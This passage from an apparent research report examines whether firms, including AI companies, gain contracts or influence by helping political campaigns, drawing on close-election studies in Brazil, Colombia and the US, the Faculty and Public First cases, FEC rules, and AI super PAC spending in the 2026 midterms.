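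If the member in the invented case feels she owes someone, it might be the engineer who sat in her office until two in the morning fixing the voter list, or the founder who rang her when the polls were bad, rather than the company. If the engineer moved to a competitor, her goodwill could move there too. However, a person can also get credit for an organisation's help. Party leaders do not formally decide how the super PACs associated with them spend money, but Fong assumes that members credit the leaders anyway, because everyone connects the two. An AI company whose founder is a public figure might benefit in the same way until the founder leaves or becomes unpopular.

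The debt also ends when the politician leaves office, so a company would have to keep finding new politicians to help. It could help candidates before they first win office, though a newcomer might stay for twenty years or lose her seat after two. Newt Gingrich and Kevin McCarthy campaigned for challengers, which in Fong's view gave the two Republican leaders grateful newcomers as well as a better chance of a majority.

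Fong suggests that leaders can act as brokers in favours, because a leader whom many members owe can usually find one who can help. A company could use this by giving money to a leader's super PAC instead of helping members directly. The members would then be grateful to the leader, and the leader would have a reason to listen to the company because they will need more money in two years. The company wouldn't need a personal tie to each member, but the leader could use the members' gratitude for something else.

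## Close elections and government contracts for donors and campaign suppliers

A legislator can return a supplier's favour with a vote, an absence or a meeting, which are hard to value, while a mayor who controls a town's budget can return it with money. Records of government contracts also show the firm and the amount, so researchers can check whether firms that helped a winning candidate did better afterwards than firms that helped a losing one.

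### What a narrow win can show

Simply comparing firms that backed the winner with firms that backed the loser would mislead. A large printing firm with a good reputation will get work from the town hall whoever wins, and it may also be better at predicting the winner. Its contracts would then look like a reward for its support.

The close-election design, which the Zambian study of reciprocity also used, avoids this problem. Imagine 100 towns in which a few dozen votes separated the two candidates for mayor. In each town, one print shop made flyers for the winner and another for the loser. Luck settled these races, so the winners' shops should on average resemble the losers' shops in size, quality and connections. If 43 of the winners' shops get a town contract over the next three years and only 31 of the losers' shops do, then, apart from chance, the difference of 12 is due to the candidates'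 victories. Real elections are rarely that close, so researchers also use races with wider margins and estimate what the difference in contracts would be at a tie.

This comparison measures the effect of the victory, not the effect of the flyers. The winner's printer may be an old friend who would have got the contract without printing anything. The winner may also have shut out the shop that worked for his opponent. If shops that stayed out of the election got contracts in 37 towns out of 100, backing the winner would add 6 contracts and backing the loser would take away 6, so a shop that picked a side in an even race would gain nothing on average.

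### Firms that sold goods and services to Brazilian campaigns

Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026), in *The Economic Returns of Firms’ Political Connections*, applied this design to Brazil's mayoral elections of 2008 and 2012. They studied firms that donated to candidates, firms that sold them goods or services, and firms whose owners belonged to a party in a candidate's coalition. The suppliers handed out flyers, ran advertising, organised events or sold fuel, and the candidates paid them from campaign funds. Because it includes these suppliers, the study is the closest available to the case of an AI company with campaigns as customers.

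Brazilian mayors have many ways to help a firm. They appoint the officials who write tender specifications, and they can call emergency tenders to avoid the formal bidding process. Single-bidder tenders account for 30 to 40 percent of spending. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto matched the firms to town contracts in up to eight states over the three years after each election.

Campaign suppliers of candidates who narrowly won were 38 percent more likely to get at least one government contract than suppliers of candidates who narrowly lost. Among suppliers that got any contracts, the winners' suppliers got contracts that were 39 percent larger as a share of the town's budget.

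| Firm's tie to the candidate | Effect of a narrow win on the chance of a contract | Effect on the size of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sold goods or services to the campaign | +12 percentage points (38%) | +39% |
| Donated money | +15 percentage points (37%) | +72% |
| Owner belonged to a coalition party | +2 percentage points (20%) | +40% |

Suppliers' and donors' chances of a contract therefore rose by about the same amount, although donors had given their money away and suppliers had already been paid for their work. The donors' lead in contract size is much less certain, because it rests on 323 candidates and the gain almost disappears under one alternative specification. The size estimates for both groups also meet only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. They leave out firms with no contracts, so a candidate's victory affects which firms are compared.

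The 38 percent figure is firmer, but it depends on how suppliers are counted. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto averaged the results across each candidate's suppliers, so a candidate with three suppliers counted as much as one with 200. When they counted each firm separately, the gain fell to between 3 and 7 percentage points, on a base of a little over 20 percent, and was clearly different from zero only in the widest sample of races. Perhaps a firm gains more from being one of a few suppliers than one of many, since a mayor can find work for three firms more easily than for 200.

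They also followed firms year by year around the 2012 election. Before the vote, firms on the two sides did equally well. A gap opened in the new mayor's first year. It peaked in the second year for suppliers, at about 9 percentage points, and for donors, at 10 to 12 points, and in the third year for firms with party members as owners. The gains had faded by the fifth year, when the mayor's four-year term was over.

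That is a short time for durable leverage to last. Some of these mayors won a second term, and their suppliers may have kept their advantage. Some of the narrow losers probably won in 2016 and brought in their own suppliers. The average for the later years combines these cases, so it cannot show whether a supplier's advantage lasts as long as the mayor stays in office. But flyers and fuel are easy to buy elsewhere, and the suppliers had clearly not become so entrenched that they kept their lead whoever was mayor.

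### Return favour, discount or familiarity

A mayor does not obviously owe anything to a firm that his campaign paid in full, but the firm may have done him some favour that he returns with contracts. It may have charged the campaign less than usual because it expected contracts later, which would make the discount a hidden donation. Or the candidate may have learned during the campaign that the firm does good work.

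To look for discounts, Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto examined firms that had served campaigns in more than one town. If a firm cut its prices where it expected contracts, its campaign sales should be lower in the towns where its later contracts were larger. Instead, where a firm's campaign sales were 10 percent higher, its later contracts were about 1.3 percent larger. This is only weak evidence against discounts, because the records show the total each candidate paid, not the price of each item. A printer that made twice as many flyers at 40 percent off would still report higher sales.

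The main evidence for a return favour is a difference between industries. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto used an index of corruption by sector and found that suppliers in more corrupt sectors gained more from a candidate's victory than suppliers in less corrupt ones. They found no such difference among donors. Firms also hired no more workers and paid no more in wages after their candidates won, so the extra revenue went elsewhere, perhaps to the owners, to investment or to politicians. They consider these results suggestive evidence of an exchange of favours.

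They accept that they cannot rule out familiarity as an explanation. It should matter most where quality is hard to judge in advance, as with an advertising agency. The index rates fuel retail as highly corrupt, and a candidate learns little about petrol by buying it for a few months. So familiarity probably does not explain all the gains, though it could explain a good part of those in other trades.

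Firms with party members as owners also gained when their coalition won, although hardly any of them appear in the records as donors or campaign suppliers. Belonging to the mayor's circle therefore seems to bring contracts even without any recorded help. Party ties do not explain the suppliers' gains, because fewer than 2 percent of suppliers had an owner in one of the coalitions. Personal friendships might explain them.

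Familiarity could be the most relevant explanation in the case of an AI company. Suppose the member in the invented case makes her campaign manager her chief of staff. He already knows how the company's software works and who to call when it breaks, so he buys it for the office. The company has gained a customer that may come to depend on it, but he would have done the same for any supplier he trusted.

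Brazil banned corporate donations in 2015, but such a ban still lets firms sell flyers or software to candidates. In these elections, selling to a candidate raised a firm's chance of winning a government contract about as much as donating did.

### Donors to the party in power

Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014), in *The Spoils of Victory*, studied firms that gave to candidates for the lower house of Brazil's Congress in 2006, when the Workers' Party held the presidency. They compared candidates who took the last of their coalition's seats with those who just missed one. Public-works firms, most of them in construction, each received an extra $74,000 to $185,000 in federal contracts when a Workers' Party candidate they had supported narrowly won, or 14 to 39 times the average contribution. Public-works firms that gave to the party's allies in government had no detectable gain.

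Brazilian legislators do not sign these contracts, but they can propose projects for the budget and press the government to release the money and hire their preferred firms. The Workers' Party let its allies run ministries with large construction budgets, such as transport, but kept the planning ministry, which drafts the budget, and the most powerful post on the congressional budget committee. A deputy from an allied party may have felt as grateful to his donors as a Workers' Party deputy did, but been able to do little for them.

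The multiples measure contract revenue, not profit. A firm that donates in an even race can expect revenue of 7 times its donation, half of the 14, because its candidate may lose. If it keeps 10 percent of that revenue as profit, it gets back 70 percent of its donation. With a multiple of 39, the same firm would almost double its money. The estimates have also changed. The 2011 working-paper version of *The Spoils of Victory* put the minimum return at 8.5 times the donation.

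Boas and colleagues attribute the bargain to repeated dealings, which can sustain it without the kind of gratitude Fong found among US legislators. In the legislature elected in 2002, 76 percent of deputies ran again, and many Brazilian politicians move between local, state and federal office, so a donor can deal with the same politician throughout a career. Each side can punish the other for breaking its word. Some of these arrangements had precise terms. In a 1993 scandal, one construction firm's internal documents listed kickbacks of up to 3 percent of a project's value for each budget committee member who helped get it approved.

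### Colombian mayors who cannot run again

Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2020), in *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?*, found that donors to narrow winners in Colombia's 2011 mayoral elections received 3.3 more contracts on average than donors to the runners-up. They found this even though Colombian mayors may not serve two terms in a row, which weakens one reason to favour donors. In the town of Amalfi, one donor gave the winning candidate $3,000, or 22 percent of the campaign's revenue. He later signed 86 contracts with the town, worth more than half a million dollars, only five of which went through a competitive tender.

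Donors like him pull up the average. In *How Do Electoral Outcomes Affect Campaign Contributions?*, Rueda and Ruiz (2025) looked at the same elections and found that only 9.6 percent of the leading candidates' donors, excluding relatives, received any contract from the town. A narrow victory raised that share by at least 5.7 percentage points. Most donors to winners therefore got no contract.

How much of a campaign a donor funds seems to matter a lot. Colombia caps the total a campaign may raise, based on the number of registered voters. At 25,000 voters, the cap jumps from 58 million to 110 million pesos (about $17,000 to $32,000). Towns just above and just below that number should be otherwise similar, so Gulzar and colleagues could compare them in the same way as narrow winners and losers. In towns with the higher cap, the mayor's donors each received 3.3 more contracts on average, and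 donors' contracts were 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget.

Only the largest donors gave more under the looser cap, and a top donor's share of campaign revenue was 13 percentage points higher. Gulzar and colleagues found no sign that elections became less competitive or that a different kind of candidate won. A mayor who got a large part of the campaign's money from one donor probably finds that donor hard to refuse.

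Rueda and Ruiz also checked which donors gave again in the 2015 local elections. Donors to narrow winners were 14 percentage points less likely to give again than donors to runners-up. Candidates' relatives account for most of the difference. The law bars them from contracts with a mayor they are related to, and they seem to have given out of personal loyalty to that mayor, who could not stand again. Among the winners' other donors, those who had received a contract were 4 to 5 points more likely to give again than those who had not.

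Contracts were not given to donors at random, so prosperity could explain the difference, since a prosperous business may be better at winning contracts and also have more to give. But contracts made no such difference among donors to the runners-up, which suggests that prosperity is not the main explanation. Rueda and Ruiz think a donor who profits from one mayor learns how the exchange works and has more money to give to the next. A company that learned in the same way could hold lasting influence through a series of politicians who each owed it favours for a short time.

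### American companies and their share prices

In the United States, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) made a similar comparison in *Quid Pro Quo?*, using share prices instead of contracts, and found no benefit to donors. If shareholders expect a politician to do favours for a company that supported him, its shares should rise when he narrowly wins. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports that the study covered 18,744 races for Congress, governor and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010. A victory raised the donor's share price by an average of 0.05 percent, which could easily be chance. The researchers also compared share prices with betting odds during 119 Senate campaigns and again found no clear link.

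Share prices should reflect any kind of favour that investors expect, including softer regulation, but they are a poor way to detect small ones. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch say they can rule out an average gain above 0.3 percent of a firm's value. The median firm in their data was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 in an election cycle. For that firm, 0.3 percent is $3 million, or 800 times what it gave. If it had earned the 14-fold return of the Brazilian builders, and all of that had been profit, it would have gained $52,500, or about 0.005 percent of its value, which is far too little to show up in its share price. The study is strong evidence that one more friendly politician does not greatly raise a large company's value, but it does not rule out favours of the Brazilian size.

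*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) points the other way. It compared firms that backed winners and losers in close special elections to the US Congress, which fill vacant seats. The winners' backers did better by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. For a company worth $1 billion, that is at least $17 million, which seems like a lot for the election of one member. Special elections are rare, so a few unusual races could have a large effect on the estimate. The much larger study is probably the better guide to what happens on average.

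Research on votes in Congress also gives little evidence that contributions have much influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles and found that, in three out of four tests, contributions from PACs had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make members less supportive. They also analysed House members' ratings from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on the 100-point scale, whereas replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. When they followed the same members over time, the effect of the money disappeared.

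Their explanation is that no single group gives candidates enough to matter. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, and candidates for Congress raised over three times as much from individuals as from PACs. Companies appear to recognise this, since 40 percent of the 500 largest had no PAC.

### Who controls the spending

Part of the contrast between these countries comes from how campaigns raise money. In 2006, companies provided 55 percent of the funds of candidates for Brazil's lower house. Colombia's leading mayoral candidates had five donors on average. A politician with so few donors will notice losing one, while a member of the U.S. Congress can usually replace a PAC that gave her $1,700.

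Officials' freedom to choose who gets a contract may matter even more. Gulzar and colleagues report that Colombian mayors have discretion over about a quarter of local spending. For the smallest contracts, the town needs to advertise for only one day, and donors sometimes know in advance when to look. Contracts in this category were 28 percent larger for the winner's donors than for the runner-up's. In the United States, career officials run most federal tenders, and contractors may not give to federal campaigns. But Shaw (2019), in *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban*, identified at least seven companies with active contracts that gave to political committees in the 2018 election cycle.

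Favouritism also varies within the United States, as it should if discretion is the explanation. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, examined federal contracts from 2004 to 2015. They scored each contract on seven warning signs, such as a lack of rival bidders, and compared contracts that the same agency had awarded in the same state for the same type of product. An increase in a firm's political donations from $10,000 to $5 million raised the score modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the agencies least protected from political pressure, it raised the score by a further third.

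Most of the effect came from donations to the president's party, similar to the Brazilian finding about the Workers' Party. The warning signs do not prove favouritism, and firms that give millions may differ from others in ways the comparison does not account for. The American and Latin American results fit together reasonably well if contracts depend on whether the donor's friends control the officials who award them. In that case, an AI company seeking contracts would gain more from helping a mayor, a governor or a president than from helping the first-term House member in the invented case.

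### Contracts and control over policy

A contract is an easy favour to grant because the town needs fuel anyway and few voters care which filling station sells it. In the repayment condition, c is close to zero, so a little gratitude or a faint hope of future help is enough to decide who gets the contract. For a committee member who wants to remove a testing requirement from a bill, c is likely to be higher, and she also needs a majority on her committee.

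Boas and colleagues chose to study contracts partly because a contract benefits one identifiable firm and involves less ideology than a vote on regulation. For the same reasons, contracts are good evidence of favours but a poor guide to how much policy a donor could buy. If a legislator weakened a rule on AI testing, every AI developer would benefit, including any that supported the legislator's opponent, so a company that wants a reward for itself alone has reason to ask for a contract.

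McChesney's point that contributions do not show which side has more power also applies to contracts. Colombian mayors can demand a share of a contract's value, known as a *mordida*, or bite. A court sentenced Samuel Moreno, a former mayor of Bogotá, to 18 years in prison for taking 2.79 billion pesos, 14 times his annual salary, from a contractor.

Contracts could still lead to influence over policy if they make a government dependent on the company. An AI firm that moves from campaign work into government work, as Faculty did in Britain, may end up running systems that officials use every day, and the next politician in charge would find it much harder to replace than a company that prints flyers.

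## Case histories of campaign technology firms

Faculty, a London AI company, did data modelling for a winning campaign. It won even more government work once the people it had helped were out of power, whereas the Brazilian campaign suppliers' advantage had faded by the fifth year.

### Faculty after Vote Leave

Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, hired Faculty to model data. The firm was then two years old and traded as Advanced Skills Initiative. Ben Warner's profile on the London School of Economics website describes him as the architect of the campaign's data and marketing strategy. His brother Marc is Faculty's chief executive.

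Faculty was a hired contractor, so the campaign's leaders did not obviously owe it anything after they won. But they knew its work, and some of them came to power in July 2019, when Cummings became chief adviser to the new prime minister, Boris Johnson. Ben Warner's team built a model of the 2019 general election that came within one seat of the result, and he then advised the government on data. He and his brother both attended meetings of the scientific group that advised ministers on the pandemic, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* reported.

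According to The Week's *Vote Leave's AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*, Theodore Agnew, the minister responsible for promoting digital technology in public services, owned Faculty shares worth £90,000. A consultancy that Cummings owned had paid Faculty almost £260,000 over two years, and neither side would explain why.

Between early 2018 and the summer of 2020, Faculty won at least 13 government contracts, worth about £3 million in total. Under one of these, worth £400,000, it analysed social media posts, utility bills and credit ratings to help with the pandemic response. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* notes that the government asked no other firm to bid because it had waived the usual competition rules to save time.

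Faculty's lawyers denied that Cummings had given the firm preferential treatment, and said it had won its health service contract in a tender that he did not influence. The government said Agnew had no role in awarding the firm's contracts. The dates partly support Faculty, since its contracts began about a year and a half before Cummings had a job in Downing Street. But The Guardian reported that the firm's work spread rapidly through the government once he arrived.

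Faculty then lost its patrons when Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020 and Johnson resigned in 2022. Marc Warner said the company would "never again" work in politics, according to Global Venturing. In July 2024 the Labour Party, which had opposed leaving the EU, came to power. If Faculty's contracts had been a reward for helping Vote Leave, they should have stopped by then.

Faculty's public contracts grew instead. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* puts them at about £45 million over the three years to late 2024, or £15 million a year, compared with a little over £1 million a year in the earlier period. The two totals come from different counts, and governments everywhere were spending more on AI, but the gap is very large. In August 2025 Faculty won £1.5 million of work listed on Contracts Finder as *AI Proof of Concept Services to Support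 EU Reset* (2025). The "reset" is Labour's attempt to improve relations with the European Union, which Faculty's former client had campaigned to leave. Weeks later the Home Office chose Faculty to help build its AI systems, in a contract worth £600,000 at first and up to £6 million if extended.

Competence is one explanation for this growth. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, hired Faculty without a competition on the grounds that no other company had the expertise. *Computing* reports that some people doubted this. If no other company did have the expertise, the institute depended on Faculty in the sense used earlier, for reasons unrelated to the referendum.

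Faculty also lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week from May 1 to June 28, 2024. The arrangement ended six days before the election, after which Kyle became technology minister. An entry in the parliamentary register of interests, reproduced by Consolidate, lists the help at £36,000, or about £4,000 a day, though the figure may have covered a longer placement that the election cut short. Faculty later placed someone in Kyle's department as well, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. Matt Clifford, who became the prime minister's adviser on AI in January 2025, had owned shares in Faculty but had sold them by late February, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

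The loan to Kyle was free help to a politician who was likely to be in power within months. Warner may not have thought of it as a return to politics, since advising a politician on AI policy is different from modelling voters. A firm can replace lost patrons by giving such help, though it has to guess who will win.

None of these reports identifies a law or regulation that a minister changed because Faculty asked. The firm did demonstrably gain business. In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty and make Warner its own chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). BusinessCloud puts the price at more than $1 billion.

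### Public First and the courts

The argument about Faculty took place mostly in newspapers, but a similar one about Public First went to court, where judges could read the officials' emails. Public First is a British policy and research firm with no connection to the US political group Public First Action. The firm's founders, James Frayne and Rachel Wolf, were friends of Cummings and had worked with him. Frayne and Cummings had campaigned together against the euro about 20 years earlier, and against a regional assembly for north-east England in 2004.

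In early February 2020 the Cabinet Office hired Public First to run focus groups before a speech by the prime minister. Cummings had no part in that decision. On February 27 officials urgently needed to test messages about the coronavirus. Public First already had focus groups booked for that evening, so officials had the firm use them to test the messages instead. The next day Cummings strongly recommended that Public First continue, and Alex Aiken, the head of government communications, agreed.

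The firm worked for three months before it had a formal contract. One official complained in an email that the firm was getting all the work because its people were "Dom Cummings / Lee Cain's mates" (Cain was Johnson's director of communications). Cummings told the court he could not give civil servants orders but had expected them to follow his suggestion. He said knowing the firm's people well was "a bonus, not a problem", because he needed people he could trust.

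Civil servants did limit the deal. An early proposal allowed for up to nine months of work and £2.5 million. After the government's purchasing agency objected, the contract ran for six months with a maximum of £840,000, and the government paid about £564,000.

The Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation, challenged the contract. The dispute was about apparent bias, which exists in English law if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. Nobody claimed that the decision was actually biased. In *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, the High Court judge, O'Farrell (2021), accepted that the emergency justified hiring a firm without a competition, and thought friendships were unsurprising in such a specialised trade. But she held that, because of those friendships, officials needed to be able to show that they had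 chosen the firm on objective grounds. They had set no criteria, had not searched a government database of more than 300 suppliers, and had not asked any other agency if it could do the work. She ruled that this gave rise to apparent bias.

The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling seven months later. Burnett, Coulson and Carr (2022), in *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, reasoned that if the law allowed the minister to skip a competition, a fair-minded observer would not expect him to hold an informal one. Using the database would have taken six to eight weeks. They also held that O'Farrell had no basis for rejecting officials' unchallenged evidence that only two firms could have done the job in time. They doubted that the rule on apparent bias, which developed around judges and bodies such as planning committees, covers a direct purchase. Markson (2022), in *Cabinet Office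 wins court appeal over contract awarded to Cummings-linked firm*, reported that the Good Law Project planned to take the case to the Supreme Court.

The appeal settled only whether the contract was lawful, not whether Public First would have got the work if Cummings had never met its founders. He says he chose people he knew to be good, and the firm's earlier job for the Cabinet Office makes that plausible. But he knew they were good partly because they were his friends and former colleagues, an advantage that an equally good agency run by strangers did not have.

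This familiarity might also explain some of the Brazilian suppliers' contracts. It differs from a favour owed, since Cummings need not have felt any debt to Public First. In the invented case, familiarity could be worth a lot to the company in sales, but the company could not use it to make the member strike a testing requirement that she wants to keep.

### Technology staff inside the 2016 US campaigns

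Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft already had plenty of business when they sent employees to help US presidential campaigns in 2016. For *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, Kreiss and McGregor interviewed staff at the four companies and the digital directors of several campaigns, and observed the companies at the Democratic convention. They found that the companies wanted to market their products, sell advertising and build relationships that would help their lobbying. *Partisan Programming*, a report by Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group critical of the practice, quotes a passage in which company employees said that helping candidates get elected was a way to build relationships with their future regulators.

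Facebook, Google and Twitter advised campaigns on advertising, which voters to target and what to post, sometimes down to the choice of photo. Endeavors' *Hashtag Politics* (2017) describes how Google came up with a day-long livestream for Rand Paul, a Republican candidate, whose staff travelled to the company's headquarters to develop ideas. Microsoft mostly supplied software behind the scenes, including the email system for the Democratic convention. The companies employed separate teams of Republicans and Democrats, and Google and Facebook offered their staff's help free to every presidential campaign.

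Donald Trump's campaign had few digital staff and relied heavily on this help. The companies' employees suggested when to buy advertisements around his speeches and prepared responses to attacks he was likely to face in debates, according to the Benton Institute's *How Facebook, Google and Twitter 'embeds' helped Trump in 2016*. Hillary Clinton's campaign had more than 200 digital staff and turned down similar offers, VICE News reported. Trump's campaign therefore benefited much more from the companies' offers.

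One member of Trump's digital team said they would not have won without Facebook. Trump himself told *60 Minutes* that his "power in terms of numbers" on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram had helped him beat opponents who spent more, but he was talking about his own followers. A politician who believes that a company's product won him the election may still credit himself rather than the company.

Trump's first administration was tough on the companies. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating users' privacy. In May 2020, two days after Twitter added fact-checking labels to his posts, Trump signed an order that aimed to weaken social media companies' protection from lawsuits. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and the Federal Trade Commission brought a monopoly case against Facebook that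 December.

Trump did not personally direct all of these cases, and goodwill may have softened some decisions that never became public. But if the companies hoped their help would protect them from serious regulation, it did not. By then many Republicans believed the platforms were biased against conservatives, and Democrats blamed Facebook for Russian interference in the election. In terms of the repayment condition, going easy on the companies had become politically damaging, and gratitude was too weak to outweigh the damage.

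The companies' fear of losing Trump's business may also have weakened their position. His campaign spent nearly $90 million, half of its advertising budget, on digital platforms. Any seller might provide free staff to a customer of that size, so advertising revenue could explain most, though probably not all, of what the companies did. Campaign for Accountability cites a report that at least one company's political team had no revenue targets because of its role in government affairs. It also found that a Google manager had helped the company's lobbyists while selling advertisements to campaigns.

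The same group raises the possibility that politicians go easy on these companies in advance. Greg Abbott, as attorney general of Texas, dropped an antitrust investigation of Google in 2014 while he was running for governor. The group admits that no evidence connects the two events. The record would look the same whether a politician feared Google's influence or had decided that his case was weak.

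All of these cases became known because somebody found them suspicious, so they are a poor sample. Reporters had reason to investigate Faculty because it won contracts. They had much less reason to look at a data firm that worked for the losing side in 2016 and won just as many contracts, or one that worked for Vote Leave and won none. Measuring how much the referendum helped Faculty would require following all the firms that worked for either side. Even that would cover only one referendum, whereas the Brazilian researchers could compare firms across many close elections.

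The bias could also run the other way, because researchers can't study discreet favours that nobody challenges. The emails about Public First came out only because the Good Law Project sued. Individual cases can refute a sweeping claim, such as that helping a president guarantees gentle treatment, but they cannot show how often suppliers get what they want or what Faculty would have earned if Remain had won.

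### When free technology counts as a contribution

Shannon McGregor called the companies' help in 2016 "digital subsidies", and told The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) that it had raised concerns about illegal contributions. In the United States, a corporation may not give a federal candidate anything of value, including goods or services for free or at less than the usual price. In principle, letting a candidate use $20,000 worth of software for free is the same as writing her a cheque for $20,000.

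A company can avoid this in two ways. It may serve a campaign on the same terms it offers similar customers outside politics. It may also charge campaigns less, or nothing, if its reasons are commercial rather than political. *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), issued by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), gives examples of the FEC allowing and refusing such arrangements. In 2012 the FEC let AT&T charge political committees lower rates for processing donations by text message, because the rates reflected the volume of business and the work involved. In 1996 it told CompuServe, an early online service, not to give campaigns free accounts in return for publicity and goodwill.

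The 2018 opinion concerned Microsoft, which wanted to give candidates and parties extra protection against hackers at no additional charge. Microsoft argued that a successful attack on a campaign would badly damage its reputation, and that the service would give it valuable data about online threats. It would offer the service to both parties, non-profit organisations and campaign vendors. The FEC agreed that these were commercial reasons and that the service was not a contribution.

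Critics thought the FEC had gone too far. Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) pointed out that Microsoft did not plan to offer the same free service to its non-political customers, and warned against letting corporations secretly provide free goods. A critic quoted in Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018) called the decision "a loophole you could drive a truck through". Another company can rely on the opinion only if its plan is the same in every important respect, but almost any technology company can say it wants to protect its reputation and collect useful data.

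Facebook similarly told Congress that the help its staff gave in 2016 was "sales support" of the kind its commercial clients also received. Campaign for Accountability replied that some of the help campaigns received was not available to ordinary advertisers. Google, for instance, let candidates post statements at the top of its search results during debates, and Trump's appeared there during a debate he had refused to attend.

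In the invented case, the company charged the candidate the ordinary price, but it also gave her early access to its new software, which is harder to judge. The company had a business reason if it needed a few customers to test the software and she was the first to volunteer. But if it chose her because of the committee she might join, the months of exclusive use could count as a contribution, because her opponent could not get the same terms. An outsider would have trouble telling which it was, since the company could truthfully say in either case that it wanted a test customer.

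The rule therefore discourages the kind of help most likely to create a favour owed. A service open to every campaign on equal terms is usually legal, but a candidate has little reason to feel grateful for it. She is more likely to feel grateful for a special service meant to win her goodwill, which is also more likely to break the law. But corporations may give to super PACs, so an AI company could supply free software to one that supports her. The rule also covers only help in connection with elections, so it leaves out most help she receives once she is in office. British law is looser, and allowed Faculty to lend Kyle an employee weeks before an election as long as he declared it.

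### AI companies' own rules for campaigns

AI companies restrict political uses of their products more tightly than the law does. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to ban campaign and lobbying content. Since September 2025, its rules have allowed political writing and policy research but prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Under these rules, a campaign might ask Claude for help with a speech on housing, but not for a list of the voters most likely to respond to it.

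Campaigns use the products despite the rules. By September 2026, 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, though they may have used it partly for scheduling, research or bookkeeping, which does not necessarily break the rules. That number probably leaves out many users, since employees can use their own accounts and consultants can bill a campaign for their services without listing the software they used.

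A candidate who subscribes to an OpenAI product has a much weaker tie to the company than campaigns had to Google in 2016, when, according to Google's head of elections, her team typically sat in campaign offices or had daily calls with campaigns. OpenAI's engineers don't need to know who the candidate is, and the candidate can cancel and switch to a competitor the same afternoon.

The rules could still give a company some leverage. If many campaigns break a rule that is rarely enforced, the company can cut off any one of them at a bad moment and cite its terms. A candidate who knows this may hesitate to criticise the company just before an election. The threat would work best against a campaign that relied on the company's model to contact voters, and hardly at all against one that ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Enforcing the rules against only one party's candidates would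 also raise the question of whether the company was acting for commercial or political reasons, which the FEC asked about Microsoft.

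## AI companies' election spending and how politicians responded

In the 2026 midterms, AI money reached candidates mostly as advertising. Super PACs concerned with AI policy spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks that disagreed about how much the law should restrict AI companies.

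### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Its Republican arm is American Mission, and its Democratic arm is Think Big. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its website promised "enduring infrastructure and momentum" as well as short-term wins (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

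Public First Action, a non-profit with three allied super PACs, wants stronger safeguards. It opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them, and it supports export controls on AI chips. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Neither gift may be used to influence an election, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

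The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group with $40 million for public education can save its other donors' money for elections. The restriction also suits a company that does government work, since federal contractors cannot legally give to super PACs.

The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards, and that Public First Action's head, Brad Carson, would accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it were comprehensive enough. Leading the Future even supports the version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, that the governor signed.

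Estimates of the money vary widely because non-profits don't have to name their donors and some counts exclude non-profits. CNBC's figure of more than $200 million comes from the groups themselves. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a count of only AI-focused PACs, which had raised $107 million by mid-August.

### Alex Bores and the price of an example

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for an open US House seat in Manhattan. His original bill required independent safety tests, much like the bill in the invented case. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. The changes brought the law closer to California's, which a governor might have wanted without any help from donors, so they are not clear evidence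 of a favour to the industry.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in June's Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups brought the total on his side to $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

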